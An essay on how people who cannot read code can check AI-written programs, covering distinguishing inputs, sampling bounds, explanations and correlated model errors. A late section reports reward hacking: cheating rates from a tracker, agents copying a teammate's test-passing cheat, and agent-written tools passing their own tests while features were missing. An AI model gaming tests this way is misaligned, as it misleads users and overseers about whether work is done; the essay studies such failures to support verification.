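Ji and colleagues show that software can miss an input that distinguishes the remaining programs if it searches only some of the possible inputs. They describe a tiny language with nine programs that take two numbers, x and y, including one that returns the smaller number, one that returns the larger, and one that always returns 0. Suppose the user wants the smaller number. Asking about (1, 2) and then (2, 1) is enough to identify that program. But if the software considers only inputs in which x is 0 and y is not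 negative, six of the nine programs return 0 every time. The search would find no difference between those six and stop, even though five of them are wrong.

Tiwari and colleagues designed their software to stop once its most uncertain input no longer separates the top-ranked programs, even if other inputs could still distinguish between candidates. This spares the user questions about unlikely candidates, but the software stops too early if the right program ranks low. The tools competing with Socrates stopped when the candidates agreed on a fixed set of inputs, and they failed on unseen inputs for a similar reason.

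### The same outputs so far, or the same outputs always

Two Python versions of "keep the first occurrence" show how programs can be observationally equivalent on many inputs and still differ on others. Lahiri gives the first as a typical answer from a language model:

```python
def with_dictionary(items):
    return list(dict.fromkeys(items))

def with_loop(items):
    result = []
    for item in items:
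        if item not in result:
            result.append(item)
    return result
```

The first version uses each item as a key in a dictionary, which cannot hold the same key twice. The second goes through the list and copies each item it has not already copied. Both turn [3, 1, 3, 2] into [3, 1, 2], and they agree on every other flat list of ordinary numbers. But given [[1, 2], [3], [1, 2]], the second version returns [[1, 2], [3]], while the first stops with an error because a Python list cannot be a dictionary key.

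Whether this difference matters depends on which inputs the program has to handle. Lahiri's request concerned a list of integers, and the two programs are equivalent on such lists. The dictionary version would fail if someone later used it on a list of map coordinates, each stored as a small list.

The software may not count the error as a difference. TiCoder ignores crashes when it scores a test, so with only these two candidates the list of lists would score zero. Chan and Cotterell count a crash as a distinct output, which would separate the programs. Tiwari and colleagues treat each missing result as different from all others, which makes inputs on which many candidates fail seem especially useful to ask about.

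Outputs also don't show how fast a program runs. A user who checks both programs on four numbers wouldn't notice a difference, but on a list of 100,000 different numbers, the loop makes about five billion comparisons, while the dictionary version does about 100,000 lookups.

### Why no general test for equivalence exists

No procedure can decide equivalence for every pair of programs. We can change the loop version so that it first runs any program M and ignores its result. The new version gives the same outputs as the old one if M finishes, and never returns anything if M runs forever. We could therefore use a general test for equivalence to determine whether any program finishes, and Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no procedure can do that. Rice's theorem of 1953, which Chan and Cotterell cite, extends the result to every non-trivial question about what a program computes.

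The question can still be answered for particular programs. For example, a person can prove that the two versions above agree on every list of integers.

Restricting the programming language can make it possible to determine whether any two remaining programs differ. For example, the programs that Jha and colleagues studied have no loops, so they always finish. If the set of possible inputs is also finite, a solver can determine whether any input makes two of these programs produce different outputs.

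Socrates treats each loop in a program as a fixed number of repetitions, so Barnaby and colleagues can guarantee equivalence only up to that number. They checked the final programs by hand. For example, a faulty program for removing duplicates might compare each number with only the three before it. A check limited to lists of up to four numbers would not detect the error, because the program is right on all of them, but it would keep the second 1 in [1, 2, 3, 4, 1].

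Chan and Cotterell instead compare programs on a random sample of inputs, usually 64, and stop any program that takes too long. They varied the sample from 2 inputs to 256. Larger samples split the candidates into more groups, so the software settled on the right group less often, but when it did, the program was more likely to pass the final check.

### How many correct cases acceptance takes

Even a perfect equivalence test could show only that all remaining candidates do the same thing, so the user no longer has to choose between them. They might all be wrong, like the rule that turns "Ken McMillan, II" into "K. II". To accept a program, the user also needs to know how often it will fail in real use.

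A random sample of real cases can put a limit on that. If the program fails on a share p of cases, the chance that n random cases all come out right is

(1 − p)ⁿ.

Setting this to 5% and solving for p gives

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ ln 20 ÷ n ≈ 3 ÷ n.

If n random cases produce no failure, the failure rate is below about 3/n with 95% confidence. Here, 95% confidence means that a program with a higher failure rate would pass all n cases less than one time in twenty.

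The cost rises quickly. The students who answered Socrates's multiple-choice questions took 48 seconds per question on average, and at that pace the checking would take:

| Failure rate to rule out | Cases needed, all correct | Time at 48 seconds each |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10 | 29 | 23 minutes |
| 1 in 20 | 59 | 47 minutes |
| 1 in 100 | 299 | 4 hours |
| 1 in 1,000 | 2,995 | 40 hours |
| 1 in 10,000 | 29,956 | 400 hours |

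Checking real cases means judging outputs, and the same students took 56 seconds to supply an output. At that pace, ruling out a failure rate of 1 in 1,000 would take about 47 hours. A short name takes only a few seconds to check, though, so the method is practical only for some jobs.

These figures assume that the person notices every failure. The programmers in the study who judged logical statements recognized only 49% of the incorrect ones. Someone who caught failures at that rate would need about 6,100 cases to rule out a failure rate of 1 in 1,000, which would take more than 80 hours.

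The limit also applies only to cases like those sampled. The first 300 rows of a spreadsheet are not a random sample if the file is sorted by country, and this year's rows may not resemble next year's.

Passing many tests does not replace trying a program on a sample of real uses. In *A Study of the Reliability of Agentic AI-Generated Programs*, Shafique, Miller and Heymann (2026) had AI agents rewrite ten Linux tools from their manuals. One was make, which builds software from its source code. The new version passed all the tests the agents had written and went through more than 20 rounds of auditing by other agents, yet at first it could build little beyond a simple C program. The researchers found the missing features only when they used it to build the Linux kernel and 17 other packages, and adding them took about another week.

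Another tool, `less`, passed 1,217 of 1,221 tests even though eleven of its options did nothing. Some of the tests checked only that the program accepted an option, not that it had any effect.

### Why distinguishing inputs do not count

The answers from the questioning should not be added to the sample. Strict elimination removes any program that disagrees with one of them, so the chosen program was certain to agree with them all.

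Suppose that 1,000 candidates are each right on a random half of all inputs. After ten questions, about one will have matched every answer by luck. Treating those ten answers as a random sample would put that candidate's failure rate below 26%, when it is 50%.

Chan and Cotterell's mathematics includes a correction for random cases that also helped to choose the program. For a program with starting probability p₀, the limit becomes

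(ln(1 ÷ p₀) + ln 20) ÷ n.

With a starting probability of 0.5, the upper bound on the failure rate after n cases is about 3.7/n. With a starting probability of 1 in 1,000, it is about 9.9/n, so ten cases would show only that the failure rate is below 99%. If a case fails and someone repairs the program, the repaired program needs a fresh sample of cases, because the repair was designed to pass the old one.

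Even the corrected limit does not apply to distinguishing inputs, because the software does not choose them at random. It picks inputs on which the candidates disagree, and these may be rare in practice. It skips inputs on which all the candidates agree, even though they may share a mistake there.

The questions are still useful for finding disagreements between candidate programs, even though a random sample is better for estimating how often the final program fails. In the earlier list of two thousand names, thirty had three words. A random sample of 60 rows has about a 40% chance of missing all thirty, while a question about "Mary Ann Evans" exposes the difference immediately.

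### Rare failures that cost a lot

Random sampling and distinguishing inputs can both miss some failures. If a program fails on one case in 100,000, a random sample of 2,995 cases will miss the failure 97% of the time. Distinguishing inputs will also miss it if every candidate fails in the same way.

Shafique and colleagues found a failure of this kind in grep, a tool that searches text for patterns. A pattern with 27 plus signs in a row can require more than 100 gigabytes of memory. Few people would type such a pattern, so ordinary use is unlikely to reveal the problem. Comparing the AI-written version with the human-written one would not have revealed it either, because both use the same library to handle patterns.

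The researchers found the problem by fuzzing, which revealed 24 distinct failures across both versions of the ten tools, 19 of them in the human-written versions. Software can detect a crash or a hang automatically, so it can try vast numbers of inputs without taking up anyone's time. But it cannot detect a wrong payment or a wrongly deleted file unless someone has specified what should have happened.

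A failure rate also doesn't measure how much harm each failure does. One wrong name in 1,000 may be tolerable in a mailing list. A program that makes a million payments a year at the same failure rate would get 1,000 of them wrong, and a single very large one could matter more than all the others. For such programs, the user should list the cases where an error would do the most damage and check each one. If there are many large payments, the user should take a separate random sample of them, since a sample of all payments may contain hardly any.

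### What to ask, what to sample and what to report

For a program that matters, these points suggest the following procedure:

1. To select a program, ask about the inputs that best separate the candidates, and let the user skip a question or answer "none of these". Continue until the search finds no further difference, and record where it looked.
2. Settle on one program before drawing the sample.
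3. Decide what failure rate is tolerable and divide 3 by it. Check that many random cases from the data the program will really run on, leaving out any that came up in the questioning.
4. Separately, check the cases that would be most costly to get wrong and any that look unusual.
5. If any case fails, reject or repair the program. A repaired program needs a new random sample.
6. Report the reason for stopping, the number of random cases and failures, the resulting limit, and the special cases checked.

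For the list of two thousand names, the user might check 300 random rows, which would take 15 minutes at three seconds each. A single name like "Ken McMillan, II" would have only a 15% chance of being in that sample, so the user should also search the list for commas. The report could then read:

"We stopped after two questions because the remaining candidates agreed on all 2,000 names. We checked 300 other randomly chosen names and found no errors, so the error rate in this list is below 1% with 95% confidence. We also checked all seven names that contain a comma. We have not tested the program on any other list."

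## What is lost when the user cannot read the program

The user who checked 300 names never looked at the program itself. A programmer could have opened it and might have noticed problems that none of those names would reveal. Suppose a shop owner asks for a program that removes repeated customer numbers from a list, and a language model writes this:

```python
def remove_duplicates(items):
    if len(items) > 1000:
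        items = items[:1000]
    return list(dict.fromkeys(items))
```

The program gives the right output for every short list, but when given 5,000 different customers, it drops 4,000 of them without a warning. Anyone who reads Python would probably spot the limit in seconds, but someone who only tries a few short lists will never see its effect.

Questions about outputs can make up for some of what a reader would notice:

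| What a reader can notice | Could a question about outputs replace it? |
|---|---|
| A branch that no example has reached | Usually, if software finds an input that reaches it |
| A suspicious step that suggests a new test | Only if another candidate behaves differently there |
| Slow running | No, but software can time the program |
| A security hole | Only if someone thinks of the attack |
| Carelessly stored data | No, unless the user also sees what the program stored |
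| Effects on other systems | No, unless software records them |

### Branches and the tests they suggest

A branch is a part of a program that runs only under some condition, like the line that cuts the list to 1,000 items. Coverage-guided fuzzing or symbolic execution can often find an input that reaches one. Here the software could not shrink that input to four numbers, but it could show the shop owner a question that is easy to answer: "The program received 1,001 different customer numbers and returned 1,000. Is that right?"

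This question is worth asking even if every candidate program has the same limit. A system that asks only where candidates disagree would skip it. But a large program may have thousands of branches, most of them harmless, and a reader can often tell which ones look odd.

Reading the program also helps people think of new tests. In the letter-pair task that Peleg and colleagues describe, the first program returned the last two letters of the text. A programmer who sees this can give an example with the most frequent pair in the middle, such as "cababc". The next program always returned the second and third letters, so the next example put the pair somewhere else. One of the researchers, who already knew the right program, reached it after seeing four candidates. Rejecting wrong programs one at a time might have required going through 674.

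If the right program is among the candidates, a search for distinguishing inputs can automatically produce the same tests a reader would think of. Reading is hardest to replace when every candidate is wrong, because a reader may still notice a mistake they all share and think of a test that exposes it.

### What outputs do not show

A user who sees only a program's outputs cannot spot needless steps that leave those outputs unchanged. On one of Peleg and colleagues' tasks, 10 of the 11 developers who could only give examples accepted a program with such steps. The outputs don't show slowness either, but it is easy to measure. The user only has to say how long the real list will be and how long they are willing to wait.

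Security is harder to check with examples. Wu, Ge and colleagues (2026), in *Last Secure Code Benchmark*, describe a program that imports documents from archives. It can handle every ordinary archive correctly and still let a specially made one write files outside its own folder. To measure how common such flaws are, they took 150 real vulnerabilities and removed the code around each one, from a single function to a large part of the project. Six AI agents then rewrote the code from descriptions that never mentioned security.

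The new code worked on 73.6% to 91.3% of the tasks, depending on the agent. But even the best agent wrote code that both worked and resisted the known attack on only 25.1%. The researchers built every task around a known vulnerability and favoured difficult tasks, so ordinary code is probably safer than this. Still, a user who checked only that the software worked would have accepted a lot of insecure code.

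A non-programmer could easily say whether an archive should be able to overwrite files elsewhere on the computer, but someone has to think of asking. Comparing candidates won't help if they all have the same security flaw, and the agent that wrote the code may not think of the question either. According to *SecureVibe* (2026), agents that write insecure code usually fail to plan and test for security requirements that nobody stated. Wu and colleagues also found that agents almost never avoided weaknesses that depended on an unstated policy. Asking the user about such policies could be especially useful, since the shop owner knows better than any programmer which staff may see a customer's address.

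Software can show users a program's stored data and its effects on other systems so that they can check them. A program that sends invoices might return "Done" whether it emails each customer once or twice. Software can run the program in an isolated copy of the system, then list the messages it tried to send, the files it changed and the records it deleted.

Such a list has two weaknesses. First, the user may not understand what an entry means. Wu and colleagues mention reports of AI-written code that stored API keys, which work like passwords between programs, in plain text. An entry such as "Saved settings.txt" would not alert most people to that. Second, the list covers only the runs that someone tried. If the program deletes old records on the first of each month, a test on the twelfth won't show it, but a programmer could see the instruction in the code.

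### Explanations in plain language

An obvious substitute for reading code is to have a language model explain it. Virk and Liu (2025) tested this in *Non-programmers Assessing AI-Generated Code* with marketing and sales staff who had no professional experience of programming or data science. The participants read explanations of eight analyses of 27 weeks of sales data from a fictional TV company. Llama-3.1-70B had written both the explanations and the code, which the participants did not see.

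The researchers made the task easier than it would be in ordinary work. They corrected the explanations by hand to match the code. On every task, they warned participants that the AI often makes mistakes and asked them to restate its methods in their own words. The three best performers received a $6 bonus on top of the $8 everyone earned.

Even so, the 10 people in the first survey did not catch any flaw consistently, and all of them missed some flaws that could lead to bad decisions. Many of these flaws took no technical knowledge to recognize. When the task was to maximize sales, the AI considered only values within the ranges the company had already tried, so it never tested spending more on advertising than before, and nobody objected. Most people also failed to notice that an analysis of sudden peaks in sales ignored holidays. Participants were better at spotting a mistake in a step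 than at noticing that a step was missing.

Virk and Liu then ran a second survey with 18 other people. Each person read four explanations split into separate steps, and four that also gave two alternatives for each decision. The clearest difference was on a task about setting a price between $800 and $1,200, where the AI had tested only $1,000:

| Form of the explanation | People who caught the flaw |
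|---|---|
| Ordinary paragraphs (first survey) | 5 of 10 |
| Separate steps | 8 of 9 |
| Separate steps with alternatives | 4 of 9 |

The groups are so small that a difference as large as 8 of 9 versus 4 of 9 would arise by chance about 13% of the time. The alternatives also did not always get in the way. On four other tasks, the people who saw them found the most flaws, although those flaws had little to do with the alternatives. Separating the steps probably helps people notice simple mistakes, but the evidence for anything beyond that is weak.

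The language model is also old. A current one would make fewer of these mistakes, but those that remained might be harder to notice. In ordinary use, nobody corrects the explanation before the user reads it, so it may describe a different program from the one that runs.

Some participants wanted concrete results instead of descriptions of methods. A chief marketing officer complained, "we're just supposed to trust the results." A table of predicted sales at $800, $900, $1,000, $1,100 and $1,200 would have exposed the pricing flaw at once, because four of its five rows would have been empty. Explanations may work better with a few well-chosen outputs beside them.

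### A readable document between the request and the code

A free explanation can leave out the very detail that is wrong. Yuan, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Guiding Human Validation of LLM-Generated Code via Verifiable Literate Programming*, try to prevent this by translating most of the code into English with fixed rules. Their system works as follows:

1. A language model writes a program in Python.
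2. Fixed rules turn the program into a structured document in English. The language model describes only the parts that the rules cannot make readable, mainly calls to code libraries.
3. The language model links each requirement in the user's request to lines of the document. It looks for missing steps, extra steps and details that the request left open.
4. The user answers questions about the suspicious lines, and the system repairs the program and updates the document.
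5. Once the user has approved the document, the system checks how the program uses libraries. A separate tool searches for inputs that break any general properties the user approved, such as that a sorted list must contain the same items as the original.

Suppose a user asks for two scores to be combined without saying how, and the document contains the formula (A + B) / 2. The system asks whether the user wanted the average. In the shop owner's program, the limit of 1,000 would appear in the document as a line with no matching requirement in the request, which is one of the warning signs the system checks for. But users normally look only at the lines the system highlights, so if it failed to highlight the limit, they would probably miss it too.

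Yuan and colleagues examined bugs in code by two language models and judged that 156 of 191 bugs from DeepSeek V4 Flash and 169 of 203 from Claude Opus 4.7 were visible in such a document. Nearly half of the visible bugs came from details that the request had left open, and many of the rest were missing steps, needless steps or wrong values. The hidden bugs typically involved misused libraries, side effects and similar problems, which a user could not recognize without knowing Python. However, experienced programmers decided which bugs were visible, and a non-programmer might see fewer.

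In the main experiment, the system raised the share of correct programs from 28.7–73.2% to 65.4–93.5%, depending on the language model and the benchmark. This experiment used a simulated user, a language model that could see the reference solution.

Yuan and colleagues also tested the system on eight people, half of whom had little programming experience. Each person did two of the eight tasks with this system and the other six with three rival methods. They rated this system highest for finding problems and understanding the code, and the share of programs they got right fell between the simulated results for the two language models. But the less experienced half made only eight attempts with the system, far too few to show how well it works for non-programmers.

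The document can also be hard to read. One sample line is "Normalize input_values with scale = 2.0 then return to normalized", which a non-programmer may find no easier than Python. With GPT-5.4, the system asked about 9 questions per task on general programming exercises and 86 on tasks from finance papers. If each question took 48 seconds, as Socrates's did, 86 would take more than an hour. Between a third and a little under half of the questions led to no change in the code.

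### Running the program to see if it works

Most people do something much simpler. Fawzy, Tahir and Blincoe (2026), in *From Prompting to Verification*, surveyed 162 people who create software by describing it to an AI. A third were non-developers, a third were novices and a third were professionals. They rated their agreement with statements about their habits from 1 to 5, and the median answers were:

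| Statement | Non-developers | Novices | Professionals |
|---|---|---|---|
| I usually run the code once to see if it works | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| AI code sometimes looks correct but behaves incorrectly | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| If there is an error, I reprompt instead of debugging by hand | 4 | 4 | 3 |
| I sometimes give up on debugging because I can't understand the code | 4 | 3 | 2 |

The groups were about equally aware that the code might be wrong and about equally likely to run it to find out. They differed more in what they did when something failed. About 45% of professionals said they always checked the code before using it, and the only people who said they never did were non-developers.

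These habits are self-reported, and professionals may have overstated how careful they are. The differences also seem to reflect practice more than job title. The three groups no longer differed significantly once Fawzy and colleagues accounted for how long people had used AI for coding, how many hours a week they did so, and how much they coded without it. People who did more coding without AI checked its code more often and reprompted less. But nearly half of the non-developers never coded without AI.

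Running a program is a good test when its mistakes are visible in the result. *How Researchers Use and Verify AI Coding Assistants* (O'Brien, Milewicz and Eisty, 2026) collected 527 accounts from researchers who program. More than half of those who had asked for a chart judged the code by looking at the chart. Anyone can see that the labels are too small, but a chart can look perfect even if the program dropped a fifth of the data before drawing it. Such mistakes are easy to miss when preparing data, which was the researchers' most common task.

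Some of them used a better method that doesn't require reading the program. One made two small data files for which the right answer was obvious and ran the program on them. A non-programmer could do the same with data for a few customers whose orders they know by heart.

### How much reading is worth

Reading a program is an unreliable way to check it. Without tests, the programmers in the TiCoder study judged only 40% of the tasks correctly, although the programs were short. A quarter of the SQL experts' queries were wrong, and in the FlashProg study people with more programming experience did not make significantly fewer errors. Non-programmers may therefore lose little by being unable to read the program.

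That argument is partly right. A few good tests are often better than reading alone for finding out what a short program does. This may be why the developers in a study by Peleg and colleagues accepted wrong programs more often when they could mark code but not add examples.

But FlashProg's users were judging text extracted from documents, so knowing how to program had little chance to help. The programmers in the TiCoder study had to decide whether short programs gave the right outputs. Neither study tested whether readers notice an unexpected limit, a readable password or an instruction to delete files. Reading the code should have its biggest advantage in such cases, because it can reveal something no one thought to test.

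Even people who can read code may not read it. In *(Im)Paired Programming*, Balepur, Baumler and colleagues (2026) had 54 computer science students build a small web game. Half used an agent that edited their code directly. The others used a chatbot that gave only short, general snippets, so they had to write or adapt the code themselves. The students with the agent finished faster and made fewer mistakes, but they did much worse on questions about their own code.

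These students could review every change the agent made, but some saw no need to because they could preview the website. The seven students who accepted changes one file at a time scored 78% on the questions, compared with 62% for the six who let changes through automatically. Both groups were small, however, and the students who accepted changes one file at a time already knew more about web programming. Even they scored below the average of the students who had used the chatbot.

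### What programmers lose as well

Reading code takes time, and there is more and more of it to read. In Wu and colleagues' largest tasks, the code that the agents had to replace averaged 4,120 lines. At ten lines a minute, reading that much would take almost seven hours. Määttä, Arif and colleagues (2026) note in *How Do Software Professionals Evaluate AI-Generated Code?* that developers tend to avoid the effort of understanding code when finishing the task comes first.

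Only 19.4% of the accounts that O'Brien and colleagues analysed mentioned reading the code, while 52.8% mentioned running it and 2.8% mentioned automated tests. People's choice of checks varied little with programming experience. One researcher admitted to reading less as the code became longer and more complicated.

Once a program is too long to read, programmers miss untested branches, security holes and unwanted effects on other systems, just as users who cannot read code do. Both groups need software that times the program, searches for untested branches, tries known attacks and records what the program changes.

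Non-programmers cannot read even a small part of the program when it matters. A programmer can search 4,000 lines for the dozen that delete records or send payments and read only those. They can also check whether an explanation matches the code. If every candidate makes the same mistake, they may recognize it and write a test that comparing the candidates would not have suggested. Non-programmers can judge only the cases and explanations they are shown. Before they use a program that can delete records or send payments, someone who reads code should check those dozen lines, even if nobody has time for the rest.

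## When one AI system writes the code, the alternatives and the questions

Someone who cannot read code depends on the cases that software shows them, so it matters how the software picks those cases. In FlashFill's relatives, ordinary software finds both the programs and the inputs on which they differ, and it works the same way whether or not the user approves of the result. With a language model, everything except the user's answer can come from one system:

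| What the model writes | What can go wrong | Example, for the request to remove duplicates |
|---|---|---|
| The program | It fails on inputs that nobody asks about | It drops every customer after the thousandth |
| The rival candidates | They repeat the program's mistake | All of them keep one copy of each number |
| The test inputs | They miss the inputs on which candidates differ | None of the lists contains a duplicate |
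| The proposed answers | They repeat what the program does | The user sees only [3, 1, 2] and approves it |
| The wording of the question | It fits several meanings | "Should the result have no repeats?" |

A mistake in one row may do no harm. For instance, a long enough test list would expose the program that drops customers. But if one model misreads the request, the same misreading can appear in all five rows, and each will seem to confirm the others.

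### When all the candidates agree

When all the candidates behave alike, the software stops without asking anything, and the user may take the agreement as a sign that the program is right. Valentin, Madadi and colleagues (2025), in *Estimating Correctness Without Oracles in LLM-Based Code Generation*, worked out how good a sign it is. Their "incoherence", I, is the probability that two programs sampled for the same request give different outputs on a random input. The error, E, is the probability that one sampled program gives a wrong output. Two programs that disagree cannot both be right, so

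I ≤ 2E.

If two samples disagree 10% of the time, a single sample must be wrong at least 5% of the time. This assumes that each input has only one right output, which isn't true of a request such as "suggest a seating plan". The disagreement rate sets no upper limit on the error rate, because if every sample makes the same mistake, they never disagree, however often they are wrong.

Valentin and colleagues tested 16 language models on two sets of short Python exercises, with ten samples per exercise. When a model wrote any wrong programs for an exercise, its samples disagreed with each other in about two-thirds of cases. In the other third, the samples agreed, so comparing them did not reveal the mistake. Sampling 50 programs instead of ten raised the detection rate by only eight percentage points.

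Agreement among the candidate programs is still modest evidence that the code is correct. If a model makes mistakes on 20% of tasks and disagreement reveals two-thirds of them, about 8% of the tasks with no disagreement would still contain a mistake.

The size of a disagreement also carries information. He, Sharma and David (2026), in *Using Semantic Distance to Estimate Uncertainty in LLM-Based Code Generation*, group the samples by behaviour and compare each group with the program that the user would receive. The score is

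D = Σ pᵢ dᵢ,

where pᵢ is group i's share of the samples and dᵢ is the share of inputs on which it differs from the user's program, with some adjustments for crashes. Suppose that three of ten samples differ from it on one input in ten, and another sample differs on every input. The score is 0.3 × 0.1 + 0.1 × 1 = 0.13.

On competitive programming problems, a randomly chosen failed program had a higher score than a randomly chosen correct one 81% to 84% of the time, depending on the model. Chance would give 50%, and the measure from Valentin and colleagues reached 53% to 69%. On BigCodeBench, whose tasks involve side effects and often have several valid outputs, the new score reached only 67%. Disagreement is therefore a weaker guide for the code that most resembles real software. It can help a user decide which programs to check first, but a score of zero does not justify accepting a program.

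### Programs written separately

Engineers have asked a similar question about human programmers. One way to make software more reliable is to have several teams write the same program, run all the versions and use the majority's output. This works best if the versions fail on different inputs. In 1986, Knight and Leveson tested whether they do by having 27 programmers at two universities separately write a program that decides from radar data whether to authorize a missile launch. On a million random inputs, the versions failed together much more often than they would have by chance.

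Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026), in *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, repeated the 1986 experiment with AI agents. They tried 69 combinations of agent software, language model and programming language, and 48 of the resulting programs passed a similar entry test of 200 cases. Of these, 27 made no mistakes on a million further inputs. Two or more of the others failed together on 429 inputs, compared with about 115 expected if they had failed independently.

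Most of the faulty programs had the same bug. The task includes deciding whether three points fit inside a circle of a given size, and many programs measured the circle that passes through all three. That circle can be much larger than necessary. The points (0, 0), (10, 0) and (5, 1) fit inside a circle of radius 5, but the circle through all three has a radius of 13. The bug appeared in all three programming languages and in programs from several agents.

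Anyone could tell from a drawing whether those points fit inside a circle of radius 6. A search for distinguishing inputs could lead to that question if the candidates included both faulty and correct programs, but not if they all had the bug.

Voting helped, but mainly against mistakes that the programs did not share. When Ron and colleagues combined the programs in every group of three, the average number of failures per million inputs fell from 387 to 131. The worst single program failed on 10,469 inputs and the worst group on 419. Within each programming language, there were also 419 inputs on which two or more programs failed, so the votes probably removed individual mistakes and left the shared bug in place.

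That experiment covered only one task. Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues (2026), in *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code*, compared programs from twelve models on 224 contest problems. If one program fails F₁ of T tests and another fails F₂, they should share about

F₁ × F₂ ÷ T

failures by chance. With 30 tests, programs that fail six and five of them should share one. For 66% of the pairs, the overlap was significantly larger than chance would explain. On edge cases, such as the largest input allowed, the figure was 72%. These are also the cases that people are likely to forget.

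A majority vote among five programs raised reliability from 0.88 to 0.91, which was 44% of the improvement it would have brought if the programs had failed independently. That share fell to 24% when all five programs came from the same model. Changing the prompt made almost no difference, even when the new prompt called for an unconventional solution.

It is unclear whether better models will share fewer mistakes. Nogueira and colleagues found that the stronger models failed in more distinctive ways. But *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that errors overlapped more among accurate models, and among models with the same developer or base architecture. The two studies did not measure quite the same thing, because the second used multiple-choice questions and counted two models as agreeing only if they picked the same wrong option.

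*Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) shows how often a vote among models can miss a right answer that at least one of them gave. When several models got a legal question wrong, they chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. A vote among 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5%. At least one model was right on 98.4%. A vote fails when most of the models are wrong, but a user who can recognize the right answer needs only one model to offer it. Recognizing the right answer is easier when the output is a column of names than when it is an answer about Colombian law.

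### When the most common program is wrong

Dai, Liang and colleagues (2025), in *Reducing Hallucinations in LLM-Generated Code via Semantic Triangulation*, describe a task in which a program must replace each "?" in a text with a letter so that the letters of a second text appear in it in order, or report that this is impossible. GPT-4o solved the problem in 7% of samples and made the same mistake in 23%. Out of 50 samples, about 12 would share that mistake and three or four would be correct, so a vote would pick the mistake. Taking more samples would make that result more certain.

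A user could do better, because the faulty program's mistake is easy to see. It reports that "ab??e" cannot be made to contain "abcde", but replacing the question marks with "c" and "d" works. The software would very likely have a correct program to offer, since there is a 97% chance that at least one of 50 samples is correct.

Having the model write a specification doesn't solve the problem. In 73% of attempts, GPT-4o wrote a check so loose that it accepted both the faulty program and the correct one. On another task, the program had to let the user choose at least as many black balls as white ones, but it always chose equal numbers. A specification the model wrote separately contained the same mistake and accepted the program.

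Semantic triangulation has the model solve a second problem that is related to the first but needs a different method. For example, if the first program turns a date into text, the second could turn the text back into a date. If the original date comes back every time, both programs are probably right, because any mistake in one would have to be cancelled out by a matching mistake in the other.

The percentages from the "?" problem show why this can work. Two samples for the original problem are both correct with probability 0.07² = 0.0049, and both have the common mistake with probability 0.23² = 0.0529. If we ignore all other mistakes, agreement therefore points to the right program only about 8% of the time. If the model also solves the second problem in 7% of samples, but makes the matching mistake in only 1%, a correct match still has a probability of 0.0049, while a false match has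 a probability of 0.23 × 0.01 = 0.0023. A match then points to the right program about 68% of the time.

Many problems have no simple reverse because several inputs can lead to the same output. For the "?" problem, Dai and colleagues' tool has the model write two programs. The first lists every valid way to fill the gaps, and the second starts from a filled text and lists all the second texts it would satisfy. If the two programs match, the tool uses the first to reject faulty solutions to the original problem.

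In tests with three models on competitive programming problems, a successful match raised the probability that a program was correct by 16% over checks such as generated tests and specifications. When the tool could leave a problem without a choice, its choices were 7% more reliable than those of the best competing method.

Triangulation is designed to catch mistakes in the method, but it can miss a misread request. If the model takes "remove duplicates" to mean "keep one copy of each number", it will probably base the second problem on the same reading. The two programs will then match, and a user who wanted to drop every repeated number will get the wrong program.

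### Code fitted to visible tests

A program can also pass the tests because the model was given them before writing it. *Artificial or Just Artful?* (Ben Sghaier, Delcourt and Sahraoui, 2025) evaluated five fairly small models on 148 difficult programming tasks. Without the tests, the models solved 15.5% to 24.4% of the tasks on the first try. When the prompt included all the tests, they solved 37.2% to 54.7%. This range includes results from prompts that told the models not to use the tests.

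Some of that improvement may be real, since examples make a request clearer. But the study also used the same tests to judge which programs were correct, so it cannot show how much of the gain would carry over to other inputs. A program may behave well on tests its author has seen, which include the user's examples and answers, but differently on other inputs.

Reward hacking is when an AI system passes a check without doing the job. Gray Swan, a security startup, measures how often this happens in its *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, launched in December 2026. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cheated in 0.8% of runs, averaged over 25 scenarios, compared with 8.0% for Google's Gemini 4 Neon and 18.6% for its Gemini 4 Hydrogen. InternetUA's *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти* (2026), a Ukrainian news report, lists more of the tracker's results, including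 4.1% for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 and 62.8% for Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash.

The choice of model matters a great deal, but even at the lowest rate, 0.8%, there is a 55% chance of at least one case of cheating in 100 similar tasks. The rate may also be higher on harder work. *Reward Hacking Benchmark* (Thaman, 2026) tested 13 models on tasks that offered shortcuts, and models that almost never cheated on the standard tasks did so more often on harder versions.

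Such figures can also be too low. UK AISI, the British government's AI Security Institute, uses a language model to look for cheating in its tests of hacking skills. It treats the results as lower bounds because the model may miss some cases.

Cheating can also spread between agents. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, ran 17 experiments with more than 20,000 agents based on six leading models. When agents learned that any work passing the visible tests would be accepted, 33% cheated in the first round, before they could see anyone else's work. Among agents that saw a teammate's cheat succeed, 94% cheated, and 34% did so even after an AI reviewer had rejected the cheat. If the agents that write the candidate programs can read each other's work, their agreement is very weak evidence that the code is correct.

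The user's approval is also a visible check. If a developer trained a model on whether people accept its proposals, training would reward the model for every "yes", including mistaken ones. In the study where programmers judged logical statements, they accepted about half of the incorrect ones. Training on answers like those would reward many wrong proposals, especially those that look right.

### Keeping the roles apart

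The simplest precaution is to get the candidates from unrelated models and keep the agents from seeing each other's work. This helps the questioning procedure more than a vote, because a single candidate that behaves differently is enough to prompt a question. The experiments on separate versions suggest that different models share fewer mistakes than repeated samples from one model, though still far more than expected by chance. If the request leaves out something important, the models may all fill the gap in the same way.

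Ordinary software can choose the test inputs. *ExeCRE* (Dong, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) uses a language model only to describe what a valid input looks like, such as a list of whole numbers within a certain range. The system then uses fixed rules to draw about 1,000 random inputs from that description. It runs several candidate programs on these inputs and estimates each program's reliability from the pattern of agreement among their outputs, allowing for the possibility that the minority is right. It then uses the most reliable program to test and correct other code. On 182 problems, an existing method wrongly criticized correct code in 113.2 cases on average, and *ExeCRE* reduced the number to 14.0.

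The model's description can still leave out important inputs. The software also limits lists to 20 items to save time, so it would never expose a program that drops every customer after the thousandth. Running the program on the shop's own list of 5,000 customers would reveal the problem if someone compared the number of customers before and after. But real data doesn't include cases that haven't come up yet.

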